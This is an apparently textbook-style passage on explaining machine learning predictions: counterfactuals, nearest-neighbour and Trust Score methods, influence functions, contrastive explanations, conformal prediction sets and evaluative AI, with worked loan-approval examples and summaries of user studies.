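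A counterfactual should also describe a case that could exist. The law school data coded white students as 0 and Black students as 1, but the first searches returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original case. In a second test, on diabetes risk, they kept every measurement within the range found in the training data. Limits on individual values don't rule out impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

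Feasibility is stricter than plausibility because it requires that the person could make the change. Being ten years younger is plausible but useless as advice. Feasible changes may also have to be made together. Wachter and colleagues suggested, for example, combining a change in income with a change of career. The advice is valid only while the lender uses the same model.

Restricting which features a counterfactual may change can make its advice more useful but hide what an auditor needs to know. For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual included changing their race to white, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. If Wachter and colleagues had ruled out changes to race as infeasible, the counterfactuals would not have shown this. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged even though the model was the same, so a counterfactual that leaves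 a feature unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores it. It therefore seems best to run a restricted search for advice and a separate search for auditing that may change any feature.

### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual is an input that keeps its original label after a change, usually one that might have been expected to matter. For the loan applicant, an example is "Even if you had high debt, the model would still have predicted that you will repay." This is useful to an officer who doubts the debt figure, because correcting it could not change the label. The anchor from the previous section, a steady job and no late payments, extends this semi-factual to every applicant who meets both conditions.

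Semi-factuals can also save people from wasted effort. A rejected applicant with neither a steady job nor a clean payment record could learn that a clean record alone would not be enough. The explanation should also include the counterfactual that having both would lead to approval. Otherwise, the applicant may conclude that payment records don't matter.

### How counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples

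An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that finding one is essentially the same as finding a counterfactual, since both searches look for the smallest change that produces a different label. The main difference is that adversarial methods for images usually make tiny changes to many pixels, so a person sees the same picture, the correct label stays the same, and the model's new label is a mistake. A useful counterfactual changes a few things that people can recognise, and the new label may well be right. For example, an applicant with late payments may really be less likely to repay.

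Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial images fool classifiers because they lie slightly outside the range of real images. They concluded that whether a counterfactual is a possible case matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. In 2017, they did not think counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers until researchers found better ways to describe what real images are like.

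### Does a nearby boundary make a prediction doubtful?

The decision boundary separates inputs that get one label from those that get another, and the size of the smallest edit that changes an input's label is its distance to that boundary. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues presented short distances as a way to find cases where a classifier has low confidence. Distrusting every prediction that a small change would reverse goes further than their claim.

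The loan model shows the problem with this rule. It approves only people with both a steady job and a clean record, so every approval is one change away from a rejection. An officer who followed the rule would distrust all approvals and trust rejections of people with neither feature most, because they are two changes away from approval. But one of those people may have just inherited enough money to repay the loan several times over. The model has no feature for inheritance, so it would wrongly reject that person even though the prediction is far from the boundary. The audit of decision models in the first section found that real models make confident errors too.

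A prediction can also be close to the boundary and certainly correct. Suppose a program sorts people into adults and minors by date of birth. Someone who turned 18 yesterday would be labelled a minor if they had been born two days later, but the adult label is certain as long as the recorded date is right.

A prediction close to the boundary is fragile, because a small error in the input could have changed the label. If a single wrong entry in the payment record would reverse the decision, the officer should check that record first. Wachter and colleagues similarly imagined people using counterfactuals to look for mistakes in the data held about them.

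Closeness can also help decide which cases to review first, as scores do, to the extent that closeness and scores are correlated. It helps less with image classifiers that are vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an imperceptible change may reverse even a correct and confident prediction.

### Do ranges help people more than single values?

A correct counterfactual can still be unhelpful to people. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing new counterfactual methods tested them on people. Its own experiment used two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, so people can see how far the value can vary.

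In the experiment, 236 participants recruited online estimated house prices with help from a model. The data were synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market. Röber and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to receive no explanation, SHAP attributions, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Both kinds of counterfactual showed what changes would lower the predicted price by €50,000. For realism, neither could change a house's postcode, energy efficiency or monument status, or give it a construction year after 2024.

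In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation before estimating the true price. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The improvement was about 0.16 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.12 for point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for SHAP (p = 0.163). The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant, so the results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals were clearly superior.

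In the next 20 trials, participants estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing either the prediction or an explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. This casts doubt on whether intervals taught people how the model worked. Participants in the first part may simply have moved their estimates closer to the prediction they were shown.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose between letting the model estimate the price and doing it themselves. When they could see all ten features of the house, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01). When three features were hidden, the difference was not significant. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model more often probably helped on average. But Röber and colleagues did not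 vary the model's accuracy, and the experiment cannot show whether intervals helped people recognise its bad predictions. Pooled results from experiments with counterfactuals have not shown a clear gain in accuracy, as a later section discusses.

### Legal rights to an explanation

People in the EU have some legal rights to an explanation of a decision about them. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the assessment had used and how (summarised in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court said it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to giving a counterfactual, but that handing over an algorithm is not enough. Article 86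 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) delayed the rules that classify credit assessment systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether rejected applicants can rely on Article 86 before then.

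## Which past examples does the case resemble?

A counterfactual is usually an invented case, so nobody knows its correct label. One can instead compare the case with real training examples, whose outcomes are known. A loan officer who sees that the 20 most similar past applicants all repaid has some reason to believe the label "repay", even without understanding the model.

### How the comparison works

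*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a system that shows physicians which past examples a case resembles. Its model is a neural network that classifies single heartbeats from heart recordings as normal or as one of three kinds of abnormal beat. The comparison has five steps.

1. Run all the training examples through the model, in this case 81,123 heartbeats, and store their embeddings. Here an embedding is the 32 numbers that the network computes just before its scores.
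2. Embed the new heartbeat in the same way.
3. Calculate the distance between the new embedding and each stored one. The system uses Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
4. Rank the training examples by distance and keep the closest 50.
5. Show these neighbours along with their true labels.

### How to read the neighbours

The simplest measure is the share of each label among the neighbours. If 45 of the 50 neighbours are normal beats, the training data support "normal" more strongly than if only 25 are. These shares are more informative when compared with how common each label is overall. Fusion beats, which combine a normal and an abnormal beat, made up only 0.8% of the training set. Ten of them among 50 neighbours would be a minority, but 25 times as many as expected by chance.

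The order of the neighbours matters too. The label "normal" is doubtful if those ten fusion beats are the ten closest examples, but if they are the ten furthest, they may be included only because the list is long.

It also helps to check how varied the neighbours are. The system overlays their signals, so similar beats form a single clear line. If that line also matches the new beat, the training set probably contains many cases like it. If the signals have many different shapes, either such cases are rare or the model has not learned what makes heartbeats alike.

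Looking at the neighbours can reveal more than counting their labels. For one beat, most of the neighbours were normal, but a physician noticed that the normal ones had a small wave that the new beat lacked. The neighbours with one of the abnormal labels also lacked it, so the physician correctly chose that label.

The neighbours' labels may look wrong. The people who labelled the heartbeats also saw the beats before and after each one, so they gave some almost identical beats different labels. The model did not see those surrounding beats. When the neighbours' labels disagree for this reason, the officer or physician needs more information about the case, and a better model of the same input would not help much.

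Finally, one can check how the model labels the neighbours. If it mislabels several, its prediction for the new case is suspect, even if the neighbours all have the same true label. This check works best on labelled examples kept out of training, since a model can fit its training examples so closely that it makes few mistakes on them.

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that where training data are sparse, even the nearest example may be too different from the case to be relevant. This happened with the rarer heartbeats. One abnormal type made up 2.7% of the training set, and the model labelled only 70.5% of these beats correctly, compared with 99.6% of normal ones. Their nearest neighbours were often poor matches, and the physicians did not consider that a shortage of examples might be the reason.

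One remedy is to show a neighbour only if it lies within a fixed distance of the case. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, note that this rule is also easier to check, because confirming that an example is the nearest one requires access to all the others.

### Why the choice of distance matters

Distance between raw inputs and distance between embeddings can pick different neighbours. The loan model has no embedding, but the three terms of its formula (0.20J, 0.10D and 0.40JP) can serve as one. Consider a rejected applicant with a clean payment record, no steady job and high debt, and compare them with two past applicants:

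| Past applicant | Differences from the case | Distance in raw inputs | Distance in the embedding | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a steady job | 1.00 | 0.45 | Repay |
| B | Has late payments and low debt | 1.41 | 0.10 | Default |

A is closer in raw inputs because only one feature differs. B is closer in the embedding because the model doesn't use payment records for people without steady jobs, so only the small difference in debt counts.

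For images, the distance between raw pixel values is often useless. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value, although the picture looks the same and a good embedding of it changes little.

Poché and colleagues explain that neighbours in raw inputs reflect the data and show little about how the model works. To find out which cases the model treats as similar, we need a distance that depends on the model. Besides using an embedding, we can weight each feature by its importance to the model, or compare the cases' attributions instead of their inputs. Poché and colleagues found no agreement on which approach is best. For an officer who wants a second opinion on whether the applicant will repay, a distance that doesn't depend on the model may be more useful, because it is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

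Even with a suitable distance, people may misunderstand why two examples count as similar. If two images both show something red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model is responding to the shape. Poché and colleagues describe a method that tests this by changing the colour or shape in one image and measuring how much the similarity falls. The method applies perturbation to a distance instead of a score.

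### The nearest unlike neighbour

Several methods use the neighbours to measure how reliable a prediction is. The simplest uses the nearest unlike neighbour (Dasarathy, 1995), the closest training example whose label differs from the predicted one. For an applicant labelled "repay", this is the most similar past applicant who defaulted.

The nearest unlike neighbour resembles a counterfactual, but it is a real case and therefore always plausible. However, it usually differs from the applicant in several ways, because a training set rarely contains someone who differs in just one. This makes it harder to see which difference matters.

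The officer should look carefully at the nearest unlike neighbour if it is very close, but its distance means little unless compared with the distances to like neighbours. A past defaulter at distance 1.0 is worrying if the nearest repayer is at 2.0, and much less so if dozens of repayers are at 0.1.

### The Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a ratio that makes this comparison:

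Trust Score = distance to the nearest example with any other label ÷ distance to the nearest example with the predicted label

The loan model's three features are too coarse for measuring distance, since everyone who gives the same three answers is at distance zero from each other. Suppose the lender uses fuller records that include income and the size of the loan. The nearest past defaulter is at distance 1.0 and the nearest repayer at 2.0, so the Trust Score for "repay" is 1.0 ÷ 2.0 = 0.5. Any score below 1 means the case is closer to a past case with another label than to any with the predicted label. The 0.5 is therefore a warning, even though the model's own score is 0.80.

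A single odd record could produce such a warning. Before calculating the ratio, the method can remove a chosen fraction of the examples with each label, starting with those furthest from others with the same label. If the defaulter at 1.0 is far from the other defaulters, perhaps because of a clerical error, the filter may remove it. If it does and the next-nearest defaulter is at 3.0, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the warning disappears. The filter could also remove a genuine but unusual defaulter.

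Jiang and colleagues used the Trust Score to rank predictions. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the label has an even chance of being right. On five standard datasets with relatively few features, the Trust Score was consistently better than the model's own score at picking out correct and incorrect predictions, with three kinds of classifier. In a test on handwritten digits, its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and the result for the one with 100 labels was essentially negative.

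Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a very high or low Trust Score indicates whether the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier for the same inputs. This is weaker than showing that the prediction is correct, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the output of each layer is a different embedding of the input. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for neighbours in every layer instead of only the last. They reasoned that if a network mislabels an input, some layer must have moved it away from examples with the correct label, and that the neighbours' labels should reveal the change.

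For each possible label j, the method counts the neighbours that disagree with it:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, across all layers, whose label is not j

It then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used in training:

pⱼ(x) = share of calibration examples whose count, for their own true label, is at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the label with the largest p, and calls that value the prediction's credibility.

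Suppose a lender uses a network with three layers and finds 75 neighbours in each, or 225 in total, and 45 of them have a label other than "repay". If 60 of 750 calibration examples have 45 or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own true label, p for "repay" is 60 ÷ 750 = 0.08. If "default" has an even lower value, the method predicts "repay" with a credibility of 0.08. This means that only about 8% of ordinary cases have at least this many neighbours with a different label, not that "repay" has an 8% chance of being correct. The applicant may therefore be unlike the people in the training set.

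Papernot and McDaniel tested this by giving unfamiliar images to a classifier of handwritten digits. The network's usual scores averaged 33% for letters and 31% for digits rotated by 45 degrees. Credibility averaged 6% for the letters and 9% for the rotated digits. On ordinary images, the method was about as accurate as the original network.

Deep k-nearest neighbours was less dependable against adversarial examples. It raised accuracy on traffic signs from 3.0% to 74.5% under one attack, but only from 6.5% to 13.6% under another. Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on the neighbour search, which succeeded on 70% of house-number images, but it often had to change the images so much that people would find them ambiguous too.

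### Resemblance and influence

The training examples that most resemble a case may not be the ones that most influenced the model's prediction. A training example's influence is how much the prediction would change if the model were trained without it. If hundreds of similar loan applicants repaid, removing the closest one may barely change the prediction. An unusual applicant who resembles the case less may have more influence.

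The direct way to measure influence is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example would require as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. In the form given by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, the estimate is

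change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the score for one applicant. z is the training example, n is the number of training examples, and θ is the list of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example. ∇ is the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, removing one example moves the parameters less, because moving them far would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

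For example, suppose a lender has 100 past applicants, 80 of whom repaid, and its model has a single parameter, the score it gives everyone. If training minimises squared error, that score is 0.80, and the formula reduces to (0.80 − y)/100, where y is 1 for someone who repaid and 0 for someone who defaulted.

- Removing one defaulter should raise the score by 0.008, to 0.808. The true result is 80/99, or 0.8081.
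- Removing one repayer should lower the score by 0.002, to 0.798. The true result is 79/99, or 0.7980.

The estimates are almost exact. Although this model treats all applicants as identical, a defaulter has four times as much influence as a repayer because the model's error is larger for defaulters. Poché and colleagues note that examples with larger errors generally have more influence. Outliers can therefore dominate a list of influential examples.

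### How accurate are influence estimates in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. *IMU* (2025) summarises an early study by Basu and colleagues, which found that the estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining and that their accuracy depended on a network's depth, width and other design choices.

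Training is also random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence should describe how an example affects the whole range of models that training could produce. In one demonstration, removing a certain example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run, which a single retraining could easily have missed. They also derived influence functions under other assumptions, which don't require the training loss to have a single lowest point. This may help explain why influence functions work at all in deep networks.

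Researchers usually test the estimates by retraining the model without each of many random groups of training examples. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the groups and 0 means one no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the approximation of H⁻¹, which is too large to calculate exactly for most networks. Their more accurate approximation gave correlations of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the estimates over several trained models. For one image classifier, of a type that had been particularly difficult, the averaged estimates reached a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the older approximation.

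In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided the approximation by fixing all the random choices in training and working backwards through every step to calculate exactly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. When they removed random groups of 1% of an image classifier's training images, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

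The figures of 0.6 and 0.96 come from different tests. Wang and colleagues removed half of the data and predicted the average over many random training runs, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% and predicted what would have happened in one particular run. Both tests removed many examples at once, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of any single example. Still, *MAGIC* shows that the poor results of earlier methods were not due to an inherent limit on predicting the effect of removing data.

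The exact calculation requires a separate pass back through the whole training run for each prediction, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training the model again. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to examine many predictions. Its methods make fewer passes, each covering a combination of predictions, and estimate the individual results from those. They outperformed the available alternatives on an image classifier and a small language model. People who have only the finished model and cannot repeat its training cannot use this approach.

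An influence method can be tested on whether it predicts the effect of retraining, or on whether the examples it ranks highest contain what the model needed to learn. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took outputs that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, and checked whether three approximate influence methods pointed to the sentences the other model had lacked.

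Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern for phrases like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for words like "himself", and at most 35% contained the relevant fact. Many of the other sentences were still related to the output. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A keyword search found the sentences with words like "himself" perfectly, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns. A later section discusses tracing a language model's answers to its training text.

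With the methods that need less computation, a highly ranked example is a lead to investigate. If the lender finds that a wrongly recorded default seems to have lowered an applicant's score, it can correct the record, retrain the model and see whether the score changes.

### When neighbours mislead

If a model relies on a shortcut, its embedding may place examples that share the shortcut close together. The text classifier described earlier had learned to associate the word "Posting" with "Atheism", so the nearest neighbours of a text containing "Posting" would probably contain it too. Nearly all of them would be labelled "Atheism" and would therefore appear to support the prediction strongly. A Trust Score calculated in the same embedding could be high for the same reason.

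People can sometimes spot a shortcut by checking what the neighbours have in common besides their label. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented this as an example of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images labelled "basketball" showed seven Black and three white players, but they also showed a ball of similar colour, often in the air. This suggested that the ball might have contributed to the label, so Papernot and McDaniel tested the idea by cropping the football out of the photograph. The label changed to "racket", and the nearest images with that label showed white tennis players on green backgrounds. The change suggests that the ball contributed to the original label, but it doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour.

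Wrong labels in the training set mislead people in a different way, because the neighbours may really be similar to the case but have the wrong label. Neighbours can also help find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images whose neighbours strongly supported a label other than the recorded one, and found some clearly mislabelled digits and some ambiguous ones.

Loan records also lack true labels for rejected applicants, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A new applicant's neighbours therefore all come from people the lender once considered safe enough, and they may be a poor guide to anyone else.

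The lender may also be unable to show the neighbours to anyone outside the company, because they are other customers' files. Removing names may not be enough, since a person's job, income and home town can identify them. The lender could show only the neighbours' labels and distances, but the applicant couldn't check whether those people were similar.

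## Would the evidence look as good for another label?

The Trust Score compares two distances because past repayers who resemble an applicant support the label "repay" only if past defaulters resemble the applicant less. Other kinds of evidence need the same comparison. For example, if 90% of the people who repaid had steady jobs, and 90% of the people who defaulted did too, then an applicant's steady job is no evidence either way.

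Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a standard measure of this, the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(feature | label) / P(feature | any other label) ]

Here P(feature | label) is the share of cases with that label that have the feature. A positive weight counts in favour of the label and a negative one against it. In the example, the weight of a steady job for "repay" is log(0.9/0.9) = 0. If only 60% of defaulters had steady jobs, the weight would be log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, so a steady job would multiply the odds of repayment by 1.5. If 80% of applicants repay, that would raise the odds from 4:1 to 6:1 and the probability from 80% to about 86%.

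One can add the weights of several features if the features are independent, both among repayers and among defaulters. Otherwise the sum counts some evidence twice, as it would for a steady job and a regular salary.

### Attributions for other labels

An attribution method that tracks the score for one label can also track the score for another. For images, software often displays attributions as a heatmap, which colours the areas that affected the score most. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued for using models that people can understand directly instead of explaining ones they cannot. In one of its examples, a photograph of a husky, the heatmap for "flute" looks very similar to the heatmap for "husky", so the "husky" heatmap alone does little to justify that label.

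This doesn't mean the model nearly chose "flute". If the dog is the only object in the picture, covering it may change the scores for many labels at once. Software also often rescales each heatmap to the same colour range, which hides the difference between a high score and one close to zero. But someone who saw only the first heatmap might think the model had recognised the features of a husky, when the heatmap shows only which part of the picture mattered.

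Checking the second label adds nothing for the loan model, because the score for "default" is 1 − s. Each attribution for "default" is therefore the attribution for "repay" with the opposite sign. The check is useful when there are three or more labels. A later section describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues showed people reasons for two labels.

### Why this label and not that one?

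A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one label over a particular alternative. Suppose the lender adopts a new model with three labels: "repays on time", "repays late" and "defaults". An applicant with all three good features gets scores of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and someone with three "no" answers gets 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The Shapley values might then be:

| Feature | Repays on time | Repays late | Defaults | On time minus late |
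|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| No late payments | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Low debt | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.35 | +0.15 | −0.50 | +0.20 |

The steady job is the main reason why the model doesn't predict a default, but it has no effect on the choice between paying on time and paying late, which depends mostly on the payment record. Someone who sees only the column for "repays on time" will think that the steady job is the main reason for the label. We can subtract one column from another here because the Shapley values for the difference between two scores equal the difference between their Shapley values.

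Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objected that contrastive explanations mainly persuade people to accept the model's recommendation. They give reasons for the recommended label and against the others, but no reasons why another label might be right. If low debt had favoured "repays late", such an explanation would leave that out. Showing every difference, positive or negative, would answer this part of the objection. But every comparison would still include the recommended label, so it wouldn't help an officer who thinks the real choice is between "repays late" and "defaults".

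### Neighbours from each probable label

Nearest neighbours can be one-sided too, if the display includes only examples with the predicted label. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2022) tested such a display on photographs of 200 bird species. People recruited online saw a photograph, the predicted species and a confidence score, and decided whether the prediction was correct. One group of about 60 people also saw up to five of the nearest training images of the predicted species, while another group of about 60 saw no explanation. The model was right on half of the photographs.

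The group shown neighbours accepted 81.5% of all predictions. It accepted 67% of the wrong ones, which implies it accepted about 96% of the right ones. The group without explanations accepted 59% of wrong predictions and 90% of right ones. Both groups judged about 65% of all predictions correctly, so the neighbours seem to have made people more willing to accept predictions without making them better at spotting errors. The comparison is imperfect because the groups judged different classifiers on different samples of photographs.

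Taesiri and colleagues suggested that neighbours mislead people because the search finds similar images whether or not the prediction is right. They also tested classifiers that chose neighbours by matching small parts of the images and marked the matching parts for the user. With the better of these, people accepted only 47% of wrong predictions, but they also accepted fewer right ones (86%).

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) still showed five images, but took one from each of the five highest-scoring labels. 33 people saw five neighbours with the predicted label, and 27 others saw the new display. Each person judged 30 bird photographs, and about half of the predictions were wrong. (The paper quotes the earlier figure of 81.5% as the acceptance rate for wrong predictions, but it covers right and wrong predictions together.)

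| | Five neighbours with the predicted label | One neighbour from each of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 77.72% | 50.69% |
| Correct judgements overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The new display made people much more likely to reject wrong predictions, but it also made them doubt more correct ones. *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, a set of slides on the same work, reports a smaller gain for photographs of dogs, from 63.55% to 69.21%.

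These gains depend on how many of the predictions are wrong. The bird classifier was right about 88.6% of the full test set. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates there, they would judge about 83% correctly with the old display and only 76% with the new one, so they would do better to accept every prediction. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the new display helps only when more than about 29% of predictions are wrong. With a classifier as accurate as this one, it helps only if accepting a wrong prediction is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. These estimates are rough because people may behave differently when errors are rare.

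### Using the comparison to correct the label

Nguyen and colleagues also used neighbours from several labels to improve the predictions. They trained a second network, called a comparator, to estimate the probability that two images have the same label. Its training included pairs of similar-looking birds from different species, which improved it more than random pairs did. For a new photograph, the method takes the classifier's ten highest-scoring labels and finds the nearest training image for each. It then multiplies the classifier's score for each label by the comparator's score for that image.

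The slides give the example of a photograph of an elegant tern, a seabird, which the classifier had labelled "Caspian tern":

| Label | Classifier's score | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian tern | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Elegant tern | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

The order reverses, and the method chooses the correct label. The products are not probabilities, so a score of 0.31 for "elegant tern" doesn't mean the label has a 31% chance of being right.

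This method raised the bird classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The gains were smaller for comparable classifiers of cars (89.7% to 91.1%) and dogs (85.8% to 86.3%). Processing 1,000 photographs took about seven times as long as with the classifier alone.

The separate comparator was essential. When Nguyen and colleagues instead ranked the ten labels by how similar their nearest images were to the input in the classifier's own embedding, accuracy on birds fell to 60.2%. Ranking them by the comparator's score alone gave 87.7%. This is another reason to check a prediction with a distance that doesn't come from the model itself.

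### Prediction sets

Showing five labels for every case wastes time on the easy ones. A prediction set is a list of labels that can be short for easy cases and longer for hard ones. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they include the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A common version has four steps.

1. Take a calibration set of n labelled cases, again kept out of training.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the model's score for the true label. A large result means that the model gave the true label a low score.
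3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses the user will tolerate. Call this result q.
4. For a new case, include every label with a score of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the lender has 99 calibration cases and accepts a 10% miss rate. It uses the result in position 90 (100 × 0.9). If that result is 0.70, a label needs a score of at least 0.30 to enter the set. The loan applicant has scores of 0.80 for "repay" and 0.20 for "default", so the set contains only "repay". If the applicant had high debt, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.30, and the set would contain both labels.

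The method works because a new applicant from the same population as the calibration cases is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions. The applicant has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the set includes the true label. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets.

Like the blood pressure ranges in the first section, these sets reach the chosen rate only on average, not for each applicant. Suppose half of all applicants get a set with both labels. Those sets always contain the true label, so if 10% of all sets miss it, the misses are all among applicants with only one label, and one in five of those labels is wrong. An officer who reads a single label as "90% certain" would be too confident, even though 90% of all sets contain the true label.

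*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested the method in a pre-registered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. Participants chose one label for each item from all the possible labels. They were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size, even though both kinds contained the true label equally often. Varying the size of the set with the difficulty of the case therefore seems to help people.

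However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its labels is more credible. This makes it harder to say how a rational person should use a set than how they should use a well-calibrated probability. An officer who sees both "repay" and "default" learns that the model is uncertain, but she would need the scores, or the evidence for each label, to choose between them.

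### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which a person chooses a hypothesis and the system presents the evidence for and against it. The person can then do the same with other hypotheses before deciding. The system doesn't have to recommend a label.

In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could have any of seven diagnoses. The system highlights three likely ones without recommending any. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the evidence in favour includes the lesion's colour, its scarring and the fact that it sometimes bleeds. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against the diagnosis.

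Miller argues, in part, that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. He acknowledges that people might ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that considering it would probably take more effort.

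Developers have begun to build on the idea. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that presents weights of evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing such systems on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing how arguments support or attack each other.

The experiments have had mixed results. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses. Participants saw one of three displays:

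| Display | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, but with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction was enough to reduce over-reliance. The main benefit of adding evidence about the other prices was that people rejected far fewer right answers than when the prediction was only hidden. People who saw all the evidence also estimated probabilities slightly more accurately than either of the other groups, and took no longer.

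The evidence could also mislead people, and comparing labels can't help when the model's evidence favours the wrong one. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The group with Miller's approach could click to see SHAP-based evidence for and against. Their estimates were the least accurate on average, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They took about 52 seconds per person assessed, compared with 41 for people who had no help or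 only a recommendation. Only 63% of them opened the evidence on both sides every time. The model was not much more accurate than the participants, which limited how much any display could help.

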